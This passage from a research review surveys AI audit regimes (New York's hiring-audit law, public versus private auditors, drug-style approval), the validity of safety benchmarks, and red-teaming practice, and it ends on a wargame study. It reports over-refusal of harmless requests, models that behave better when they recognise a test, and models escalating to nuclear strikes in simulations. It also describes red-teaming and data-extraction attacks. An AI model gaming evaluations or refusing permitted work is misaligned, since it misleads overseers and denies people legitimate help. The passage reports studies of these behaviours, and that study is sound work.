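The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

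### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits. They did this in autumn 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each site, as a determined applicant might. An email survey found two audits that the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
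|---|---|---|---|
| With a vacancy in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have put the audit somewhere hard to find, or have paid for one and not published it. An employer without a posted notice may have sent it to applicants by email or post, which the law allows. The sample also doesn't represent the whole city, because it consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships.

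Employers can easily claim to be exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Applicants have no formal way to challenge such a claim, and the city department in charge relies on complaints because the law gave it no power to start its own investigations.

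The penalties also give employers a reason to hide bad results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. A federal discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. An employer with a bad audit may therefore be safer breaking the city's law than obeying it. Almost all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. That could be because employers withheld bad audits or because the software is fair, and the published audits alone can't show which.

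### The auditors' side

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists for *Auditing Work*. According to Wright and colleagues, several interviewees had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules. Software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil-society groups, including some to which the researchers belonged, wanted to remove the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves. The condition stayed. At AIES the same year, Kevin Wei and colleagues examined the wider problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

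Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Many of the people interviewed had audited companies they already worked with. Some also sold advice on fixing the tool, and two said this paid more than the audit. Others thought that nobody who gave such advice could be independent. In finance, a US law of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers covered by Local Law 144 had another of their own departments do the audit, arguing that it counted as independent.

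The auditors also had trouble getting data. Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, but the city put the legal duties on employers because few vendors are within its jurisdiction. An auditor may need data from a company that has no obligation to provide it. Some vendors cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. When auditors did get data, they had wide discretion over which records to use. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Another auditor's client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Cen and Alur used the law as an example of how much legislators leave auditors to decide, including what access to seek, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

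### What 116 audits contained

A year later, for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. The city has no public register of audits, and some employers had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring.

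About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little data from real hiring. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so their results could not show how the tool treated anyone. Three-quarters of the reports used real hiring data, but auditors may combine data from many employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

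Just over half the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, even though almost all ratios were above 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

Even the good ratios were uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and a further $x$ applicants did not state their group. If all $x$ belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between the rate if the tool rejected them all and the rate if it selected them all:

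$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

For example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 40 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.21.

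By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since it is unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share falls to 28%. The law doesn't require auditors to report how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, but doing so could narrow the range further.

As of June 2025, the researchers knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. They recommended that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep every audit in a public archive. They also wanted lawmakers writing future laws to consider giving auditors the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described.

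Wright and colleagues had proposed widening the law's scope to cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. A broader law could also require vendors to supply data. It is harder to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors if private firms do all the auditing, so researchers working on frontier models asked which audits governments should do themselves.

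### A three-step test for public or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, AIES, October 2024) compares audit systems in nine other areas where audits are well established to work out who should run AI audits. Eight of the systems are American, and the ninth is the European system for large online platforms. The paper divides every audit into three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Each task could go to a government body, a firm appointed by the government, a firm chosen by the audited company, or the company's own staff.

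Their test for deciding between them has three steps.

1. Judge how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer severe harm, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the auditor has to see sensitive information. In such cases independence matters more than cost.
2. Judge who could do the work efficiently. This depends on the number of audits and on who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them.
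3. Match the auditor to the answers. Highly critical audits should go to a government body or a firm that the government appoints. If an audit is less critical and there are many to do, the company can choose a private auditor under government supervision.

US officials help develop the safety checks on aircraft, and collect and judge the evidence themselves. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while officials oversee them, because there are too many devices for officials to check each one and a faulty device is less dangerous than a faulty aircraft.

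To compare the industries, Stein and colleagues scored up to seven conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). These were the four that make an audit critical, plus market concentration, the rarity of the skills needed and public attention. They used rough measures, such as salaries for skills and Google News results for public attention. They also estimated how many people at each US regulator work on audits, and how many the American generative AI industry would need at the same ratio of staff to revenue. They put that industry's 2024 revenue at $25 billion.

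| Audit | Average score | Regulator's audit staff | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
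| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The other two, online platforms and the cybersecurity of defence contractors, scored 2 and 1.86.

Advanced AI scored between 1.7, close to credit ratings, and 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. How much governments should do therefore depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If they judge the risks to be high, Stein and colleagues recommend that government bodies or experts they appoint carry out tests that concern national security and require grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could still run standard benchmarks and examine a developer's management and most of its security. Because there are few frontier developers, the number of audits might be small enough for a government to handle.

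Stein and colleagues concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of government auditors. The nuclear figure is weak support for this because it comes from multiplying a staff of about 36, in a market worth roughly half a billion dollars, by nearly 50. The aviation figure is stronger support, since it starts with about 1,800 people and an industry worth $63 billion.

They also estimated the work task by task, assuming the risks turned out to be high. Running benchmarks on one model would take one to three people one week. Four kinds of evidence would each take 10 to 100 people one month: expert red-teaming, tests that give the model extra tools, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its effects on society. These add up to 40 to 400 person-months for each model. If six developers each released two major models a year, the work would occupy 40 to 400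 full-time staff. The range is very wide, but its upper end supports the first estimate without relying on comparisons with other industries.

The main weakness of the approach is that Stein and colleagues studied who does audits now but not whether the audits work. They assumed that a system works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. The government was heavily involved in aviation, yet Anderljung and colleagues had cited the rushed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of failed scrutiny. Moving an audit from a private firm to a government body removes one conflict of interest, but that body still needs enough skill and independence to say no.

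### Approval on the model of medicines

Some people wanted to give governments that power. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), also at AIES, examined what this would require. Ezell had also worked on the FAccT paper about black-box access.

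Carpenter and Ezell defined approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Many governments require tests or reports without having this veto. They argued that combining required tests with a veto makes a company test more than it otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A drug company also expects to seek approval for new products later, and these are usually its most profitable ones, so it has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

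Approval depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because medicine mostly meets them. The table lists Carpenter and Ezell's conditions and how each could fail for a frontier model.

| Condition | Why it holds for medicines | How it could fail for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | It is a particular molecule | Developers keep updating models, and customers fine-tune them or connect them to other software |
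| The regulator can identify the responsible firms | Patents and expensive trials make them visible | One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the product |
| Tests can measure the risks | Researchers know the common dangers, such as liver damage, and how to estimate their frequency | Nobody can list all the possible harms or give reliable probabilities |
| The regulator knows when a test takes place | Companies must register their trials | A developer can run tests on its own servers and keep bad results quiet |
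| The regulator can detect unapproved development | Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement make secret sales difficult | A company can use a model in-house, and anyone with the weights can modify it |
| The industry and professions help with oversight | Few firms work on each disease, and doctors have professional standards | There are few frontier developers, but AI testing has no profession comparable to medicine |

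Carpenter and Ezell expected drug-style approval to fit AI models worst in four areas: defining the product, estimating poorly understood harms, dealing with harms that could spread, and dividing responsibility among the many organisations involved. A medicine mostly endangers the people who take it, whereas someone could use a model to attack people who have never used it. An approval system that failed in these areas could give the public false confidence. For example, it might clear one version of a model while customers used another, or require tests that missed the most serious danger.

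They did not conclude that approval was impossible, or judge whether it works well for medicines. They thought governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation while tests improved. The FDA also keeps powers after approval, such as withdrawing a drug, so its first decision doesn't have to be perfect. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that draws on their paper, was more favourable. It called for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI, after governments had taken several preparatory steps.

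By July 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, was arguing that a White House order had in practice created an "FDA for AI". It pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks over safety concerns and OpenAI had delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request. Its main complaint was that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes such vetting in general, but Carpenter and Ezell's analysis suggests why this complaint matters. A company has little reason to run better tests for a regulator if it doesn't know which results would satisfy it.

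### Assurance from the design stage onwards

A veto comes near the end of a product's development, when changes are expensive. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, proposed bringing outsiders in from the start. They borrowed the word "assurance" from accounting. In their usage, an audit looks mostly at the results of a finished system, while assurance also examines how an organisation builds and runs the system, and helps it to improve. An assurance professional would use four documents:

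- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether AI is needed to monitoring the system in use
- interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people affected by the system
- a scoring guide that rates each aspect of the work, and its result, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a template for the final report, with recommendations

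The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the first of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". A company could still refuse to be assessed, but if it agreed and then withheld its data, it would get this grade. New York's law has no equivalent.

Kim and colleagues tried their method on two systems. One was a private company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. In interviews, four employees described pressure from management to be seen using AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. One said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, which was still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. A staff member who used it said there was no way to get concrete information about its effects.

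Both cases support the argument for starting early, since a few early interviews might have saved the company the cost of its tool. But the researchers did not examine either system's data, code or measured performance, so they tested only the part of their method that relies on interviews. They also applied the method themselves, so it is unclear whether another assessor would reach the same grades.

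They then presented the method to six specialists, who mostly found it thorough and easy to learn. One specialist could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Another thought the method was less suited to general-purpose AI, which has no single purpose to judge it against. PwC, an accounting firm whose industry could sell such assessments, helped fund the research.

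### From hiring software to frontier models

Local Law 144 failed partly because nobody knew which employers it covered. This should be less of a problem with frontier developers, who are few and well known. But it could still be unclear which models are covered if each developer decides whether an updated model counts as new or whether a model used only in-house needs an audit. A regulator could avoid null compliance by requiring developers to register all such models and explain why they believe any are exempt.

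Auditors of frontier models face the same conflict of interest over payment, and it may be worse for them. An auditor of hiring systems who offends one employer can look for work with thousands of others, but an auditor of frontier models may have only half a dozen possible clients, so losing one could threaten the business. Stein and colleagues suggested funding auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. If a government body collected the fees and assigned the auditors, a developer would have less power to reward a lenient auditor.

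Access to data should be simpler in one respect for frontier developers, because they hold their own models and records, and the law can put the duty directly on them. Companies that build products on someone else's model are in much the same position as New York's employers. They may have to account for a system they can't inspect, using information that another company has no duty to share.

Frontier developers, like employers, also have a reason to hide bad results that could be used against them in court. The liability protection that Kolt and colleagues suggested would encourage honesty but could weaken injured people's cases, so a legislature would have to decide whether it covered only the act of reporting or also the harm.

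New York's law on hiring audits relies on publicity, which is a poor approach for frontier AI. The law's drafters hoped that job applicants would read the audits and avoid unfair employers, but even trained students struggled to find them. It could also be dangerous to publish the details of a test of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons, so a government body would have to read the full results and be able to act on them.

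Unlike frontier auditors, the hiring auditors also had the advantage of a single statistic defined by law, the impact ratio. It compares each group with the most successful one, so by definition it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Frontier auditors would have to agree on far more, including which tests to run and what a good score means.

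## 2024 to 2026: whether safety tests measure what they claim to

A test is valid for a claim if its results are good evidence for that claim, so the same test can be valid for one claim and not for another. A hundred multiple-choice questions about pathogens may show fairly well how many such questions a model can answer, but not whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of an ability already relies on a theory of what having that ability means.

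### How the format of a question changes the answer

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between saving some number of lives in one country and some number in another. They concluded from many such choices that the model valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They suggested that the model had "deeply ingrained biases". But their questions did not let the model answer that the lives were equally valuable.

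*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, FAccT 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 got identical scores.

The forced choices are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities. The second result doesn't prove that the model is impartial, because developers train chatbots to avoid offensive answers, and that training may produce "No preference". A forced choice could still be the right test for a system that has to choose, such as one that decides where to send ambulances. Khan and colleagues also averaged the model's ratings, whereas Mazeika's team calculated exchange rates between lives, so this was not an exact replication.

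They then tried smaller changes of format on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's full text instead of its number. The human answers varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who used only one format could easily mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

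A less direct experiment used job applications. GPT-4o rewrote 600 cover letters as pairs with opposite cultural tones, 100 pairs for each of six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The five models then rated the letters under varying instructions. The table shows the number of dimensions on which a change had an effect that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

| Change in the instructions | Dimensions affected, out of six | Largest effect |
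|---|---|---|
| Rate each letter separately instead of comparing two | 3 | 0.168 (indulgence or restraint) |
| Use a scale with four, five or six points | 4 | 0.088 (indulgence or restraint) |
| Answer as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 | 0.367 (long- or short-term outlook) |
| Give reasons before the rating | 3 | 0.770 (long- or short-term outlook) |

The effects in the second and third rows are spreads across three versions, while the others are differences between two, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Khan and colleagues treated all four changes as irrelevant to a model's values. This is convincing for changing the number of points on a scale, but less so for the two changes with the largest effects, because a career coach might reasonably judge a letter differently from a hiring manager, and a model that reasons first is doing a somewhat different task.

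They also told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompts on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94 times, so another country's answers were still a better guide to a country's opinions than those of a model told to imitate it.

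Khan and colleagues recommended that researchers who test cultural values register their methods before seeing any results, as many social scientists do, and that others try to overturn the findings by varying the format. They did not conclude that such tests are worthless. Tests with a right answer leave less room for format to affect the score, but the score still depends on the method, as it did when Google compared Gemini and GPT-4 under different conditions.

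### What more than 200 safety tests covered

Even a valid test provides evidence only about the subject it covers. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, AIES 2024) examined what the available tests covered. Its 16 authors, all at Google DeepMind, collected more than 200 tests published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documents, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They included a test only if someone had published results from using it on a generative system. A test could be a set of inputs with a scoring rule, or a method such as red-teaming.

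They classified each test by its method, the kind of output it examined, and which of six areas of risk it addressed. They also recorded how much context it considered: the system's output alone, people's interactions with the system, or the system's effects on society.

The first gap was in the kinds of output tested. Most of the tests examined only text, and none examined video. Only four examined audio, even though companies already sold systems that generated convincing speech and music.

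The second gap was in the risks covered, with few tests for malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or social, economic and environmental harm. Toxic output and the misrepresentation of groups were better covered, but gaps remained. Of the 95 tests in this area, 23% measured bias by how strongly a system associated men and women with particular occupations, and six of these examined nothing else. Few tests considered religion, age, disability or nationality.

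The third gap was in context, because most tests looked only at a system's output. Many of these tests came from developers' launch announcements, which focus on what a model can do. Outside researchers could also run such tests through an ordinary API, but they had no access to the training data or filters of commercial systems.

Rauh and colleagues showed how a valid test can become invalid when people reuse it for a different purpose. Winogender and WinoBias tested only for gender bias in software that works out which person a pronoun refers to. They became a standard measure of social discrimination as developers used them to assess bias in large language models generally. OpenAI also drew on the same approach to examine pictures from its image generator DALL-E 2.

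Developers could fill some of the gaps with little extra work, for example by transcribing speech and running text tests on the transcript. But a transcript loses sarcasm and doesn't show whether the system has imitated a real person's voice. Developers can also have one model grade another's answers, which is fast and spares people from reading disturbing material. But if both come from the same base model, they may miss the same problems.

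The counts are now old, and the search covered only publications in English. Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the tests, so the 95 tests they counted in one area could include many bad ones. The gaps are stronger evidence than the totals, because if nobody has a test for some risk in audio, a developer can't have measured that risk with an established tool.

### From a score to a harm

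Most measures of AI ethics have no convention for interpreting them, unlike the main statistic in New York's hiring audits, which was read using the four-fifths rule. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, AIES 2025) extracted 791 measures from 257 computing papers and examined how each related to the harm it was supposed to help prevent.

They borrowed a chain of concepts from safety engineering, which the hiring audits can illustrate:

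- An attribute is an observable property, such as how a hiring tool distributes its selections between men and women.
- A measure puts a number on the attribute, as the impact ratio does.
- A criterion sets the acceptable range, such as a ratio of at least 0.8.
- A hazard exists when the attribute is outside that range, so that the tool selects too few women.
- A harm is what people then experience, such as losing the chance of a job.

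Of the 791 measures, only 213 (26.9%) had an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where the threshold should be. Some criteria were too vague to apply, such as a requirement that good explanations be "stable". Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm users had experienced. The HONEST score, for example, counts how often a model completes sentences with offensive language, which identifies a hazard but does not show how the sentences affected readers.

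The measures were also concentrated on a few subjects. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of them, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together accounted for about 90%. More than half assessed the model, 42.6% assessed its output, and a quarter assessed how people interacted with the output. Some measures counted in more than one of these categories. A system can pass a separate check on each component and still cause harm through the way the components work together. For example, an accurate model may be unsafe if its users trust it too much.

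The collection ended in February 2024 and consisted of measures linked to ethical principles, so it is not direct evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. Classifying the measures also involved judgement, and the lead author did most of the classifying after the first 100. The chain is still useful for frontier models. If a model completes 60 of 100 hacking exercises, someone has to decide how many would be too many, and whether success in the exercises predicts success against a defended network. The last link, from hazard to harm, is hardest to establish for catastrophes, because checking a measure against them would mean waiting for enough of them to happen.

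### Red-teaming and "security theater"

Red-teaming seems to avoid some of these problems, because testers can look for whatever might go wrong. It was central to the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned it eight times. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 AIES paper, Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, examined six exercises and 104 research papers to find out what the term meant in practice.

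The exercises, which had little in common beyond their name, tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the DEF CON hacker convention.

| Point of difference | Range across the six exercises |
|---|---|
| Purpose | From risks to national security to any "harmful" behaviour |
| Testers | Chosen experts, crowdworkers or members of the public, or other language models |
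| Time | From 30–50 minutes a task for crowdworkers to six or seven months before release |
| Access | Usually an API; sometimes a version without safeguards, or the full model |
| Published results | From no specific examples to a dataset of 38,961 attacks |
| Response | From concrete changes in training to ideas that nobody had tried |

These choices affect what testers find. Some crowdworkers with little time kept attacking the same weakness because it easily produced harmful answers, so risks that were harder to trigger could go untested. Experts prioritized different risks and explored them in more detail. Neither group's results show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

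The testing methods in the 104 papers differed just as much. In 20, people wrote and judged the tests by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Automated searches that kept changing a prompt until it worked were used in 14, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a model's poor handling of less common languages.

Feffer and colleagues also divided the papers by whether people would agree that the behaviour was harmful. They counted 69 papers on disputed harms such as hate speech, 19 on harms that they thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private information, 14 on both and two on neither. They argued that researchers were spending too much effort on disputed harms, some of which could be acceptable in context, and that this had made models refuse harmless requests. These counts depend heavily on their classification, which treated instructions for building a bomb as a disputed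 harm. Many people who worry about dangerous capabilities would put such instructions among the harms everyone would recognise.

Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning a precaution that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. A company could report that it had red-teamed a model without saying which dangers the testers had looked for, which version they had tested, or what it had fixed. All six exercises in the paper found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Internal teams may be reluctant to recommend withholding a model, and external teams usually can't enforce that decision.

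Feffer and colleagues were warning about the use of red-teaming in public policy, not about the practice itself. Their six cases came from public reports, and they acknowledged that companies might do more rigorous work in private. They proposed a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Before it starts, testers would name the threat, the version of the model and the standard for success. Afterwards, they would report the cost, the results and who was responsible for fixing each problem. The answers would at least let an outsider tell what a statement such as "we red-teamed the model" was evidence for.

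### Who decides what a model can do

Developers choose many of the tests that make their own products look capable. *Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024), a theoretical paper from FAccT, called capabilities "contested constructions", meaning that people establish them through tests, demonstrations and publicity. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90% score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 86.4% for OpenAI's model under the heading "General". By using that heading, Google encouraged readers to treat the score as a measure of general ability.

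According to Grill, companies that want their technology to succeed also control much of the infrastructure for testing it. They decide who gets access, and they publish the scores. They also benefit from work that others do for little or no pay, because they can improve their products using the benchmarks researchers write, the grades contractors give and the mistakes users report. Failures that affect the people with the least influence may go untested.

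Grill proposed more modest terms for results. One was "test agreement" instead of "accuracy", because accuracy measures how often a system agrees with labels people chose. Grill also suggested replacing "emotion recognition" with "expression classification", because the software compares faces with human interpretations of staged images. The paper further proposed that announcements disclose conflicts of interest and explain how the test was built.

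This analysis explains why a company might publicise one score instead of another, but a conflict of interest does not show that a score is wrong. Some abilities also need less interpretation than others. If a model writes a program that breaks into a server, the break-in harms the server's owner regardless of who designed the test. By 2026, the debate over how people talk about AI capabilities had become a subject of study. Many scholars and journalists have dismissed such talk as hype meant to manipulate the public, and Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) examined it at that year's FAccT.

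*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), also from FAccT, describes how benchmarks became the usual way to measure progress. The history begins in the early 1960s, when two researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Other laboratories asked for copies, although one of the pair, Highleyman, warned that the collection was too incomplete to be a proper standard. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA began funding AI projects with fixed tasks and numerical targets, and a separate government institute ran the tests. This helped restore trust after earlier projects had fallen short of what was promised.

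Competition became more public in 2006, when Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. It released 100 million customer ratings and kept a separate set hidden so that nobody could tailor a model to the final test. The winning team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the combination, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The company had also started streaming films during the contest and now cared more about what people watched than how they rated it, so the score still measured how well a model predicted ratings but was a poor guide to what Netflix needed.

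A public leaderboard rewards people for raising the score by any available means. One dataset that developers commonly used to train language models contained examples from GLUE, a test of language understanding, so a model could score well by remembering the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists such contamination of training data among many flaws, along with the failure to separate real differences from noise. It also criticises benchmarks for relying on one-off tests of text when models increasingly work with other media and interact with people and other software.

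### What imperfect tests still caught

Despite these criticisms, developers have reason to keep testing while they wait for better methods. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Outside researchers have also sometimes forced a change. Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later, after which the company made this harder to do. Feffer and colleagues described that response as a rare exception.

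The inventors of one method reported that it recognised 78.4% of handwritten characters. When Bell Labs researchers tried it on their own collection, it recognised 19.6%. The collection was crude, but this common test was more informative than letting each laboratory choose its own, because it showed that the reported result was exaggerated.

Imperfect tests can be useful because one leaked password proves that a system can leak passwords, however unrepresentative the prompt was. A clean result is convincing only if the test is much better, and even then any finite number of queries leaves some uncertainty. Developers can therefore act on many failures from a flawed test, but shouldn't use the same test to declare a model safe.

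This defence works best when the output is harmful in itself, and less well when the supposed failure is a trait that researchers infer from a pattern of answers. A flawed test of how GPT-4o compares countries, for example, produced an alarming result that disappeared when the model could choose a neutral answer.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does in use. If a model can tell the two apart and behaves better in the test, more questions or clearer criteria won't solve the problem. None of these conference papers tested whether models do this. The closest was a study of "fake alignment", included in the survey by Feffer and colleagues, in which a model seems safe when questions are in one format, such as open-ended, but not in another, such as multiple-choice. The format alone can cause that difference, even if the model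 doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2026 that models now recognise tests more often. A test that was valid for an earlier model may therefore miss a dangerous capability in a newer one. Auditors could check for this by comparing test results with records of real use, but the companies that run the models hold the most complete records.

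## 2024 to 2026: papers on war, malicious use and biological weapons

A few papers at FAccT and AIES were about catastrophes. The researchers had few or no past cases to check their tests against, so they used substitutes, such as simulated crises and comparisons with what people can already do without AI.

### Eight nations run by language models

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) examined what such models might do if a government let them act alone, in the FAccT paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They built a wargame in which a single model played eight fictional nations that dealt with one another for 14 turns, each representing a day.

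Each nation was named after a colour and had goals that loosely resembled a real country's. Red, for example, wanted more territory and did not recognise Pink's independence. On every turn, the model wrote out each nation's private reasoning, then chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear strikes. A nation could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for the next turn. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

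They ran ten simulations for each of five models from each of three starting points: a neutral one, one in which a nation had just invaded another, and one that followed a cyberattack. To compare the 150 simulations, they sorted the actions into six levels of severity. Level $x$ has the weight

$$w_x = 2^x - 4$$

This gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. A nation that took one de-escalating, one posturing and one violent action in a turn would score 30. The escalation score for a turn is the average across the eight nations.

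| Model | Nuclear actions, neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack | Average escalation score, neutral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% | 20.87 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% | 19.10 |

The percentages are shares of all actions, so 0.21% for GPT-3.5 means about 12 nuclear actions in its ten neutral simulations. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its results are weak evidence of how products on sale behave. Rivera and colleagues included it partly because people can undo such training.

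All the models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Every model also built up its nations' armed forces in every starting scenario, although it could have disarmed. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral simulations rose from 10.15 to 26.02 between the first and last turns. Most of the other rises over that period were small enough to be due to chance.

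The score is a poor guide to how readily a model uses nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4-Base, although GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions in the neutral simulations. The score adds up everything a nation does, so 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions overall. From a neutral start, Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score of the five models but sometimes used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored twice as high and never used them.

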